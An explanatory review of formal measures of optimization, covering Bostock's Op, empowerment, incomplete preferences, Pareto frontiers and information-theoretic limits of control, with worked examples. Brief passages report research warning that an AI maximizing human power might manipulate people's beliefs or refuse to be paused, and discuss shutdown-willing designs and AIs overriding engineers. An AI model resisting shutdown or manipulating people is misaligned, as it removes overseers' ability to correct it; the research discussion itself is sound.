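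Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe on a scale from the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the AI to the expected value of a future unrelated to what people want, which is usually much lower. A robot that knocks over a vase scores slightly below the first value, while an AI that wipes out the city scores close to the second. Op cannot be used to distinguish these cases because it contains no information about what people want.

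*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments, such as simulated grids, partly because the state of the environment must be observable. Op would probably be at least as hard to use, since calculating it requires a causal model that can predict what would happen if the world changed slightly while the AI's actions stayed the same.

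Op seems better suited to the narrower task of checking whether an AI is overriding people. If engineers adjust the water level in a reservoir and an AI reverses 99% of each adjustment, its Op with respect to their adjustments is ln 100, or about 4.6. Limiting this score would help preserve the engineers' influence, but it would not prevent the AI from making a large change that did not depend on what they did.

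### Encoding what is good for people

Bostock's more ambitious proposal was to use Op to encode what is good for people. If high Op is good for an optimizer, an AI might help people by increasing their Op. Programmers could write the definition directly into the AI instead of training a model to learn it. Bostock also suggested measuring the Op of people in the AI's past, which would make it harder for the AI to raise its score by changing their preferences.

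In the leaking boat example, an AI rewarded for increasing the Op of a person reading in a dry boat could do so by drilling a hole in the boat. Similarly, a person with V = −m⁴ has an Op of 0 when nothing is wrong and 3.89 when the disturbance is 34. Measuring only people in the AI's past would prevent the AI from creating problems for them to solve, because the problems and their responses would already have happened. But those people's Op would still not show whether they had been better off with or without the problems.

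Other researchers have tried to define human good by what people can do, rather than by what they are currently correcting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes earlier work on "empowerment", which measures how much information a person's actions could carry into later states of the environment. If someone can reliably bring about any of eight states, their empowerment is 3 bits, even if they are doing nothing. The passenger with a book can therefore have high empowerment, as long as they have a working engine and a radio. Drilling a hole in the boat would usually reduce that empowerment.

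*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that the classic measure does not account for people's limited rationality, whether they achieve their goals, or how to combine the empowerment of several people. The paper proposes a replacement that measures a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might desire.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a similar objective and tests it in a simulated grid. It finds many desirable incentives, but warns that an AI with this objective might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. An AI that expects to increase people's power has a reason to keep running even when they want to stop it.

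In December 2023, Bostock proposed a different way to connect Op with human good in *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*. Bostock looks at how an optimizer changes the influence that earlier parts of the world have on an outcome. Bostock calls a part a "victim" if the optimizer completely removes its influence, and "utility-function-like" if it has much more influence when the optimizer can respond.

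A thermostat's dial is a clear example. Suppose the optimizer with V = −2m² has an adjustable target, d, so that V becomes −2(m − d)². The outcome is then:

m = (n + 4d) / 5

The weather, n, keeps only a fifth of its influence, so it is close to being a victim. Raising the dial by 1 °C raises the outcome by 0.8 °C, but would have no effect if the thermostat's actions were frozen, because the dial influences the outcome only through the thermostat.

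Bostock conjectured that victims get "a pretty rough deal", that only the parts of the past that resemble a utility function get a good one, and that an aligned AI must therefore have its creators among those parts. Here Bostock improves on the October claim in one respect, by considering who directs the optimizer as well as how much control it has. A person who can no longer affect what an AI does is in a weak position, however well the AI controls its surroundings.

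A reader objected that knowing what an agent responds to does not reveal what it wants. Both teams in a soccer match respond to the position of the ball, but they want to move it in opposite directions. The reply was that the ball is closer to a victim, because the players drive it toward a goal wherever it starts, while the position of the opponents' goal is like a utility function for each team.

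This answers the example but not the objection. Suppose someone wires the thermostat's dial backwards, so that:

m = (n − 4d) / 5

Each time the owner asks for 1 °C more, the room gets 0.8 °C colder. The dial has as much influence as before, and all of that influence still passes through the thermostat, so the dial is still utility-function-like by Bostock's definition. An AI that always did the opposite of what its creators asked would pass the same test.

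## Several goals and several parties, 2019 to 2025

Bostock's fallback claim in October 2023 was that a world with high Op might lie on a local Pareto frontier, where improving one goal makes another worse, even if it is not a local optimum of any single goal. Testing this requires a system with more than one goal. Such a system may order outcomes only partially, leaving some pairs unranked.

### A committee instead of a utility function

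According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness, the assumption that people can rank every pair of options, is too strong to describe economic behaviour. He dropped this assumption in studying preferences between gambles, but kept the others behind expected utility.

John Wentworth gives a simple example in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Someone prefers a pizza with any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If they have one of the two and are offered a swap for the other, they keep what they have. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth as long as it was free.

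An observer could give cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. These numbers never contradict a choice the person makes, but neither would the same numbers with pepperoni and mushroom reversed. Either version implies a hidden preference between the two toppings, and there may be none. Wentworth suggests describing the person as a committee of two instead:

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni lover | Utility for the mushroom lover |
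|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility. Committees like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is 2 here. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

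The committee's final outcome depends on the order of the offers. If it starts with cheese, it switches to whichever of mushroom or pepperoni is offered first and keeps that pizza even when the other becomes available. An observer who saw only one of these cases would probably infer a preference between mushroom and pepperoni that the committee does not have.

Preferences can also depend on the path a system took. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. An observer can remove the apparent inconsistency by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can never swap one of these states for the other, so no choice could reveal a preference between them.

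### A market with no utility function of its own

Wentworth came to the subject through financial markets. He explained the puzzle in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Economists say it is extremely hard to extract free money from a financial market, and coherence theorems seem to imply that any trading system with this property maximizes expected utility. So a market should have a utility function, and it ought to be possible to find it.

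*Why Subagents?* argues that a market generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Suppose Ann keeps 80% of her wealth in shares and Bob keeps 20% of his. If each has £100, together they want £100 of shares. If past price movements have left Ann with £150 and Bob with £50, together they want £130 of shares. Their total wealth is £200 in both cases, and prices could also be the same. An observer who sees only prices and totals cannot explain both portfolios with one utility function.

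The distribution of wealth is a hidden state, like the traveller's route. The market cannot have a preference between two distributions, because the traders will never choose to give one another their wealth. But Wentworth argues that the market is still a committee. It accepts an outside trade if the traders can rearrange their holdings so that none of them is worse off.

Two readers who searched the economics literature found no general proof that a market lacks a utility function, only a paper that ruled out functions of a particular kind. The argument also doesn't cover uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that a system with similar properties under uncertainty would behave like a committee of expected-utility maximizers, but called this a wide-open problem.

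He also suggested that people are better described as committees than as single maximizers, because their choices depend so much on their past. One reader asked why a mind would need unanimity when a majority could decide. Another suggested that only some parts of a mind are strong enough to block any given decision, so the decision looks unanimous among those parts. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because an observer can always decide afterwards which parts were strong enough.

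### Contracts that complete the ordering

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about one claim. He had written that an agent with an incomplete ordering need not be missing out on anything. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such an agent can usually do better by completing its ordering. They use a larger menu, with these utilities:

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
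|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, and David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. With the contract, they accept every offer, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

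The contract can fail if one kind of offer is more common. If three quarters of the offers are pepperoni for anchovy, David averages 2.5 with the vetoes and only 2.25 without them. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When the contract begins, John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with probability 1/3. John and David then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom a quarter of the time. Each gains 0.25 on average.

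The trick works whenever the preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that B is better than A and some third option C is unranked against both. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. If there is no such trio, an observer can treat unranked options as ties and number the resulting groups, which gives a utility function. Wentworth's original pizza example has no such trio. Pepperoni and mushroom are its only unranked pair, so giving them equal utility works if we assume that the person needs a small incentive to swap between tied options. The example was therefore too simple to make his point, although the market example still makes it.

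Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members of the committee gain by replacing them. They challenge economists who say that markets have no utility function on this basis, arguing that traders in such a market would be missing out on contracts that benefit all of them, and that a third party could get rich by arranging those contracts. The conclusion holds only if the traders agree on how to divide the gains, and either have similar beliefs about which offers will come or find a way to bet on their differences.

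### Planning ahead without completing the ordering

The contract helps only because the committee trades one step at a time. One critic pointed out that a committee that could look ahead would trade mushroom for anchovy if it knew it could later trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Such a committee needs only a rule against choosing a sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one. A committee that can't look ahead would never learn what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change.

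Wentworth replied that real traders seldom know which offers will come. The critic answered that they can estimate the probabilities and use them to compare plans. Sami Petersen supports the critic in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which proves that an agent can follow a rule of this kind, avoid sure losses and missed sure gains, and keep its unranked pairs. The proofs cover choices under uncertainty and make no assumption about how long or complicated the sequence of choices is.

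The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed building AI systems with unranked options so that they would be willing to shut down. The proposal would fail if such systems tended to complete their orderings. Petersen considers whether the planning rule might gradually complete the ordering, since each choice limits later ones. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It arbitrarily picks the hay and starts walking. An observer can then predict where it will stop, but the mule has not acquired a preference for hay.

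The view that best fits both arguments is that a far-sighted designer often has a reason to complete the ordering of a short-sighted system, and that natural selection often favors completing it. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case themselves. But this does not mean that every capable system has a complete ordering. The mule example shows why an observer might wrongly think so, because arbitrary choices look like preferences unless the observer sees the mule face the same choice several times, starting afresh each time.

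### Optimization as movement up an ordering

Dovetail defines an optimizing system using two orderings, and introduces utility only later. One ordering ranks states, and the other orders moments in time. The system is optimizing if its state moves up the ranking as time passes. Time can be continuous or discrete, because the definition uses only the order of the moments. Dovetail defines optimization this generally because a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems. It reserves two of Flint's measures, robustness and retargetability, for systems that contain an optimizer.

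Dovetail assumes that any two states can be compared, so a committee does not fit the definition as it stands. Requiring only that a system never move down would not fix this, because under a partial ordering a series of such steps can still end in a worse state. For example, David and John's pizza could change from pepperoni to anchovy and then to mushroom. Neither step is a move down, since each helps one of them and harms the other, but after both steps they are both worse off than when they started. A workable version would have to compare the end of a trajectory with its beginning, or allow only steps that no member would veto.

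*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), which came out of a project on Altair's earlier version of the idea, argues that even a complete ordering leaves much undecided, including when to check the state. Suppose one system stays at rank 3 for five steps, where rank 5 is the best of five, and another passes through ranks 1, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The second system wins if we compare their final or highest ranks, but the first wins if we compare their lowest or median ranks. Taking an average would treat the gaps between ranks as equal, which an ordering doesn't justify. Requiring every step to be an improvement would exclude a system that accepts a temporary setback, like a homeowner who knocks down a wall to build a bigger kitchen.

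Altair answered that he never combines the ranks along a trajectory, because only the latest state matters. If an agent cares about remembering that something happened, the memory is part of its state, so it affects the ranking. This removes the need for an average but leaves open when the observer should stop measuring. A ranking of the latest state also cannot represent the preferences of someone who cares about an event that leaves no trace, such as a runner who wants to have won without cheating.

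Chance makes comparisons harder. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes two agents:

- one achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best half the time; and
- the other achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time.

As with Altair's gambles, the ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which of the two agents above did better. It does settle some comparisons. For any utilities that fit the ranking, an agent with an even chance of the best or second-best outcome does better than one with an even chance of the second or third. A complete ordering of outcomes therefore gives a partial ordering of gambles.

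Altair's own measure, based on Yudkowsky's, ranks every gamble by converting each outcome's position in the ordering into bits. If the four outcomes are equally likely by default, the two agents average 1.21 and 0.99 bits, so the more erratic one scores higher. If the default probabilities are 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, from best to worst, the averages are 0.58 and 0.73, and the other agent scores higher. The agents and the ordering of outcomes are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due to the change in default probabilities.

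The critique concludes that a definition based on orderings has limited value if measuring optimization means turning ranks into numbers and then maximizing the average. This is convincing about measurement, and Dovetail concedes that comparing the strength of two trajectories usually takes a probability measure or a utility function. But an observer can still use the definition to recognise that a system is moving up an ordering, even without being able to say how strongly.

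### When a compromise maximizes a weighted sum

An observer could also use numbers to combine several goals, giving each a weight and treating the system as maximizing the weighted sum. If every weight is positive, any option with the highest sum is on the Pareto frontier, because an option that was better on one goal and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the highest sum guarantees only that no alternative improves every goal at once. *Supportedness in Multiobjective optimization* (2025) calls such options weakly efficient.

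The reverse is not always true. Suppose two neighbours must choose where to put a bus stop:

| Location | Ann's walk | Bob's walk |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's door | 0 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The top of the hill | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Bob's door | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |

All three locations are on the Pareto frontier, but no choice of weights selects the hilltop. Its weighted average is always 30 minutes, while at least one of the two doors always has a weighted average of 20 minutes or less.

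No set of weights selects the hilltop because it sits in a dent in the frontier. If we plot the two walks for each option on a graph, the hilltop lies on the longer-walk side of the straight line between the doors. Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yildirim (2026), in *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*, explain that convex problems have no such dents, so weights can recover the relevant parts of their frontiers, but generally not those of other problems. This matters in machine learning, where engineers often train one model on several tasks by minimizing a weighted sum of its errors. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds that no set of weights can reach some of the best compromises.

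Lotteries fill in the dents in the Pareto frontier. If the neighbours toss a coin between their two doors, each walks 20 minutes on average, which is better for both than the hilltop. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use this to prove that when an agent can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of expected utilities. So the frontier adds little to a single utility function when a system can randomize and evaluates outcomes only by their averages, but it adds more when the system must commit to a single option.

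### The cake and the bet

The weights may have to change over time if the parties disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. Both would prefer that the robot give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

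A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this plan. Suppose it sees the cake and maximizes r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Alice the whole cake when r is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake when r is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in half in between. To follow the plan, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot sees. When the cake is red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while cutting it in half scores 20.

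The robot favours Alice when the cake is red because both people wanted it to settle a bet. An observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that it likes Alice better when cakes are red. The robot's revealed ordering therefore reflects its owners' past beliefs as well as their goals, and the observer could not separate the two without knowing about the agreement. Whether the outcome is good for Bob depends on when we ask him, because he approved of the plan beforehand but gets nothing if the cake turns out to be red.

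### Testing the Pareto claim

A small example is enough to test whether high Op indicates a Pareto frontier. The results below are calculated from Bostock's definition; Bostock did not report them.

Suppose a heat pump can move heat between two rooms. Weather changes the temperature of both by the same amount, n, and the pump warms the first room and cools the second by a. Their distances from their target temperatures are:

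m₁ = n + a

m₂ = n − a

Let n vary from day to day with a standard normal distribution, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The loss for each room is the average of the square of its distance from the target. The pump follows the rule:

a = −kn + b

Here k is how strongly the pump responds to the weather, and b is a constant amount of heat that it moves every day. Substituting this rule gives:

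m₁ = (1 − k)n + b

m₂ = (1 + k)n − b

The average losses are (1 − k)² + b² and (1 + k)² + b². If we freeze the pump, a one-degree change in the weather changes both rooms by one degree, so Op is −ln |1 − k| for the first room and −ln |1 + k| for the second. The constant b appears in both losses and in neither Op:

| k | b | Op, first room | Op, second room | Loss, first room | Loss, second room | On the frontier? |
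|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.25 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 1.25 | 3.25 | No |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 9.25 | 11.25 | No |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0.25 | 6.25 | No |

When k is 0.5, Op is ln 2 for the first room and −ln 1.5 for the second, regardless of b. But setting b to 3 makes both rooms much worse, because the pump needlessly overheats one and chills the other every day. Two policies with equal Op therefore need not be on the same side of the frontier.

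Bostock spoke of a local frontier, but the policy with b = 3 is not on one of those either, because reducing b to 2.9 lowers both losses by 0.59. Bostock also spoke of individual worlds rather than policies. On a given day, if the pump's action is no larger than the disturbance, no other action helps one room without harming the other. With k at 0.5 and b at 3, about 98% of days fail this condition, yet Op is the same on all of them.

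The frontier consists of the policies with b = 0 and k between −1 and 1. It is convex, and each of its policies minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, with a weight of (1 + k)/2 on the first room's loss (three quarters at k = 0.5). When k is 0, the pump does nothing and Op is 0 for both rooms. That policy is still on the frontier, so a high Op is not necessary either.

No choice of k gives both rooms a positive Op, since heat taken out of one room has to go into the other. Tuning the pump for the greatest total Op would lead to the frontier policy with the greatest total loss. On the frontier, the two values of Op sum to −ln(1 − k²), which is lowest with the pump off and grows without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 1, the first room never leaves its target, the second swings twice as much as it would without the pump, and the total loss is 4, compared with 2 when the pump is off.

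One could defend the claim by saying that the pump with b = 3 is pursuing different goals, but only by choosing those goals to fit its behaviour. Its policy would be on the frontier if the first room's target were 3 °C higher and the second's 3 °C lower. Control engineers can similarly find utility functions to fit any stable thermostat. Op measures how strongly the pump responds, and b determines the temperatures towards which it steers the rooms.

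### Which parts of the past keep their influence

In December 2023, Bostock asked who benefits from the optimizer's actions instead of whether an outcome is good for the optimizer. As described in the last section, *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* sorts past variables by how the optimizer affects their influence on a future one. A variable is a victim if its Op is far above 0 and utility-function-like if its Op is far below 0. Variables with an Op near 0 hardly interact with the optimizer.

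A variable can be classified differently for different future variables. With k at 0.5, the heat pump halves the weather's effect on the first room and increases its effect on the second by half, so the weather is closer to being a victim for the first room and utility-like for the second. Bostock lists the variables that are victims for at least one future variable, and separately lists "total" victims, which are victims for all of them. The weather could be on both the victim and utility-like lists, unless an observer considers only the total ones.

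Bostock sees the overlap as a possible clue to where an optimizer begins and ends. A good boundary might split the past cleanly, so that nearly every victim is a total victim. An observer could also start with a boundary that is too large, try removing one variable at a time, and keep those whose removal sharply reduces the optimizer's "domain", the part of the world in which the optimizer removes the victims' influence. Bostock grants that this procedure may not always work.

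A further conjecture is that powerful optimizers have large domains and high Op within them. Bostock connects this to Yudkowsky's optimization power, because an observer can forget the victims and still predict everything in the domain. For example, someone who knows a good thermostat's setting can predict the afternoon temperature without knowing the morning's weather. With the heat pump at k = 1, however, the observer can ignore the weather when predicting the first room, but an error about the weather leads to an error twice as large in the second. An AI that drained a lake the same way whatever the rainfall would also have no domain with respect to rainfall, despite its obvious power.

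### Who gets a good deal

Bostock conjectured that victims do badly and that only the utility-like parts of the past do well. The thermostat with an adjustable dial is already a reason not to use Op to find out who does well. Each degree on the dial changes the room's temperature by 0.8 °C, and Op is the same when the dial is wired backwards and changes the temperature in the wrong direction.

Part of the problem is that Op takes an absolute value. Suppose the dial contains a small bulb that warms the room by 0.01 °C for each degree on the dial, even when the thermostat is frozen. Comp, the ratio behind Op, is then 81 for the normal dial and −79 for the reversed one. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two dials, but the sign shows only whether the thermostat pushes the temperature in the same direction as the bulb, not which direction the owner wanted.

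Now suppose two flatmates have a dial each, and the thermostat gives them equal influence:

m = 0.2n + 0.4s₁ + 0.4s₂

Here m is the room's temperature, n is what it would be without the thermostat, and s₁ and s₂ are the dial settings. Ann sets her dial to 18 °C and Bob sets his to 24 °C. On a day when n is 21 °C, the room settles at 21 °C, three degrees from what either of them wants. A third flatmate, Clara, has no dial and likes 21 °C. Ann and Bob are utility-like and Clara is not, yet she does best of the three. The conjecture that only utility-like parts of the past do well is therefore false if doing well means getting the outcome one wants. It is more plausible if doing well means being able to change the outcome, because the thermostat will not respond if Clara starts to feel cold.

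Being a victim can also be good for someone. When a drowsy driver lets the wheel slip and a lane-keeping system corrects it, the system erases the slip's influence on the car's path, and the driver is better off. Bostock could answer that the victim is the slip, not the driver, whose choice of destination still decides where the car goes. This is a sensible answer, but sorting variables is then different from sorting people, since one person can supply variables of every kind. The conjecture is most plausible for someone who is a total victim in everything they do, because they would have no way to improve their situation if it became bad.

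Charlie Steiner was the reader who raised the soccer example. A simple model supports Bostock's reply that the ball is a victim and that the goal a team is attacking is utility-like. Suppose each team moves the ball 40% of the way from its starting position, p, toward the goal it is attacking, g₁ or g₂. The ball ends up at:

0.2p + 0.4g₁ + 0.4g₂

Freezing either team raises the influence of the ball's starting position, p, from 0.2 to 0.6, so p has an Op of ln 3, or about 1.1, with respect to each team. When a team is frozen, moving the goal it attacks has no effect, so that goal is utility-like for the team, with an Op of minus infinity.

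But this doesn't answer Steiner's main objection, because opposite aims can still produce the same scores. Suppose a striker practises alone, with positions measured from the halfway line. Sending the ball from p 80% of the way to the goal at g puts it at 0.2p + 0.8g. A striker who has taken a bribe might aim for the opposite goal, at −g, putting the ball at 0.2p − 0.8g. Although only the honest striker is trying to score, the ball is equally a victim and the goal equally utility-like in both cases.

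## How information and entropy limit steering, 2000 to 2026

An optimizer that cancels a disturbance must respond to it, so its actions must carry some information about the disturbance. Bostock linked Op to the optimizer's knowledge but did not work out how much it needs to know. The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd had already proved a limit of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). The paper compares blind controllers, which act without observing the system, with controllers that observe it first. It shows that each bit of information from observation lets a controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could remove.

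### The greenhouse vent

Suppose a greenhouse vent is equally likely to be open or shut each evening. A controller can leave it alone or move it to the other position. If the vent stays open overnight, frost kills the plants.

The vent's position has an entropy of 1 bit, and a blind controller can't reduce it. Whether the controller always leaves the vent alone, always moves it or decides by coin toss, the vent is open half the time. With a perfect sensor, the controller can shut the vent when it is open and leave it alone otherwise. The vent is then shut every night, so 1 bit of information from the sensor has removed 1 bit of entropy.

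Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The vent stays open on 10% of nights, and the entropy of its final position is:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

The controller has removed 0.531 bits of entropy. The sensor also supplies 0.531 bits of information, because 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain after each reading. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) uses the same example in abstract form, with a bit that the controller can flip.

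### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The mutual information between X and A is the amount of uncertainty about the state that disappears when someone learns the action:

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

H(X) is the entropy of the state, and H(X | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known. The theorem is:

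H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

B is the most entropy that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. For the vent, B is 0.

The proof treats a controller that observes as a collection of blind controllers, one for each action. Once the controller has chosen an action, it behaves exactly like a blind controller taking that action, but on a narrower range of starting states. The average entropy of that range is H(X | A), and the action can remove at most B of it. Given the action, the average uncertainty about the final state is therefore at least H(X | A) − B. Not knowing the action can't reduce that uncertainty, so H(Y) is also at least H(X | A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

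A controller may remove less entropy than the theorem's maximum. Suppose the vent is already shut on 90% of evenings, and the controller follows the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. The vent still ends up shut on 90% of nights, so the controller removes no entropy, even though its actions carry about 0.21 bits of information about the vent's starting position.

### When optimization implies modelling

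*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) uses the theorem in the other direction. If an observer sees a system remove more than B bits of entropy, the system's actions must contain information about the starting state. It connects this to the agent structure problem, the question of whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must contain a model of its environment.

Its analogy is blocking out noise. Earplugs work without any information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones can remove much more noise, but they need information about the sound because they record it and play an inverted copy. The theorem supports the inference that information was used, but only when entropy falls by more than methods without information could achieve.

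The article also describes a game in which a computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. The article gives results for a player who sees none, one, two or all five of the computer's bits, and the same calculation gives the rest. For this game, B is 1 bit:

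| Bits seen | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A player who sees three bits removes less than 1 bit of entropy, so an observer cannot use the theorem to show that the player saw anything. The baseline B is this high because it covers every starting distribution. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player could enter 11111 every time and remove 1 bit.

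The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, Wentworth conjectured a limit on what each extra bit can contribute, but he measured optimization by how much information a sender can get through a noisy channel, so the game does not refute his conjecture.

Adding an action that the controller never uses can also make the inference fail. Suppose the greenhouse has a button that shuts the vent from either position. A blind controller could press it every evening, so B rises to 1 bit. If another controller shuts the vent every night without using the button, an observer can no longer conclude from the theorem that this controller knows where the vent was.

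Even when the inference succeeds, it shows only that the actions carry information about the starting state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* suggests that such information is probably necessary for a model of the world, but not sufficient. For example, the float in a toilet cistern carries information about the water level, but few people would say it has a model of the cistern.

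### Noisy thermometers and chaotic systems

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to controllers that correct an error by subtracting their estimate of it. Suppose a room's distance from its target temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer's errors have the same standard deviation. A thermostat that corrects the temperature by the full measured error replaces the room's error with the thermometer's. The standard deviation is still 2 °C, so the thermostat has removed no entropy, although each reading carries half a bit of information.

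If the thermostat corrects only half of each reading, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 °C. This removes half a bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. But the worse thermostat, which corrects the full reading, has the higher Op. It completely cancels a small change in the room's starting temperature, so its Op is infinite, while correcting half the reading gives an Op of only 0.69. Op leaves out the errors the thermostat adds, because they are the same in all three worlds Bostock compares.

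A controller needs new information constantly to control a chaotic system. If uncertainty about the state doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, with a controller that made small adjustments whenever the sequence came close to a target of about 0.74. The controller held the sequence there from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned immediately when they switched the controller off.

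### Shutting the vent or opening it

Entropy does not measure which outcome is better, as the example of the faulty device that kept a room in its coldest bands shows. A controller that opens the vent every night removes 1 bit of entropy, the same as one that shuts it every night. A sensor that is always wrong still supplies 1 bit of information, because anyone can find the vent's position by reversing its readings. A controller that acts on those readings without reversing them will open the vent every night, yet it is optimal by Touchette and Lloyd's standard because it turns all of its information into a reduction in entropy.

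Ranking the outcomes distinguishes these controllers. If a shut vent is better than an open one and each has a default probability of 1/2, shutting the vent has an optimization power of 1 bit and opening it has 0.

A controller can also improve the outcome while adding entropy. Suppose the vent is open every evening, and a faulty controller shuts it on half the nights, at random. The entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, but the plants survive half the nights instead of none. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control involves more than limiting entropy, though they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. It is a prerequisite for holding a system in one chosen state, but not for every improvement. Entropy leaves out how far the outcomes are from the goal, which Wentworth's account of utility as description length includes as a term.

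### Optimization as a shorter description

Entropy describes a range of possible outcomes, while Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, applies to a single state. Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimization suggests that optimizing toward any ordering a computer can calculate will lower the complexity of the state. If so, an observer could detect optimization without knowing the ordering. Altair did not write out the full argument, but it is easy to see how it would work in a simple case.

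Suppose 1,000 coins lie in a row. Describing a typical arrangement takes about 1,000 bits. Someone who wants heads turns coins over until only 30 tails are left. Fewer than 2²⁰⁰ arrangements have 30 tails or fewer, so this one can be described by a short program that lists arrangements from most heads to fewest, plus a number of at most 200 bits that gives its place in the list. The same method works for any ordering that a short program can produce. Altair expects real optimizers to have such orderings, because an optimizer that contains its criterion is only part of the system, so the criterion must be much smaller than a full description of the system's state.

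This works only if the starting state is complicated. If all the coins start as tails, a very short program describes them, and turning most of them over makes the description longer. An observer may also miss a pattern, because no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case. Altair's example is a run of coin flips that matches the binary digits of pi, which looks random to anyone who doesn't recognise it.

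A short description also does not show which way the optimizer was steering. A row of coins is as simple to describe when all are tails as when all are heads, and an AI that replaces a Minecraft city with air greatly shortens the description of the world. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that extreme solutions to optimization problems, which include the worst as well as the best, are more likely to be simple under certain circumstances.

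### Where the entropy goes

The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so two different states never turn into the same state. The greenhouse controller can still take a vent that could be open or shut and always leave it shut, but the vent's entropy must then go somewhere else. Daniel C explains this in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) and classifies optimization by where the entropy goes.

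Suppose the greenhouse controller has a blank memory in which it can record whether the vent was open:

| Stage | Entropy of the vent | Entropy of the memory | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| After the reading | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After the controller sets the vent | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

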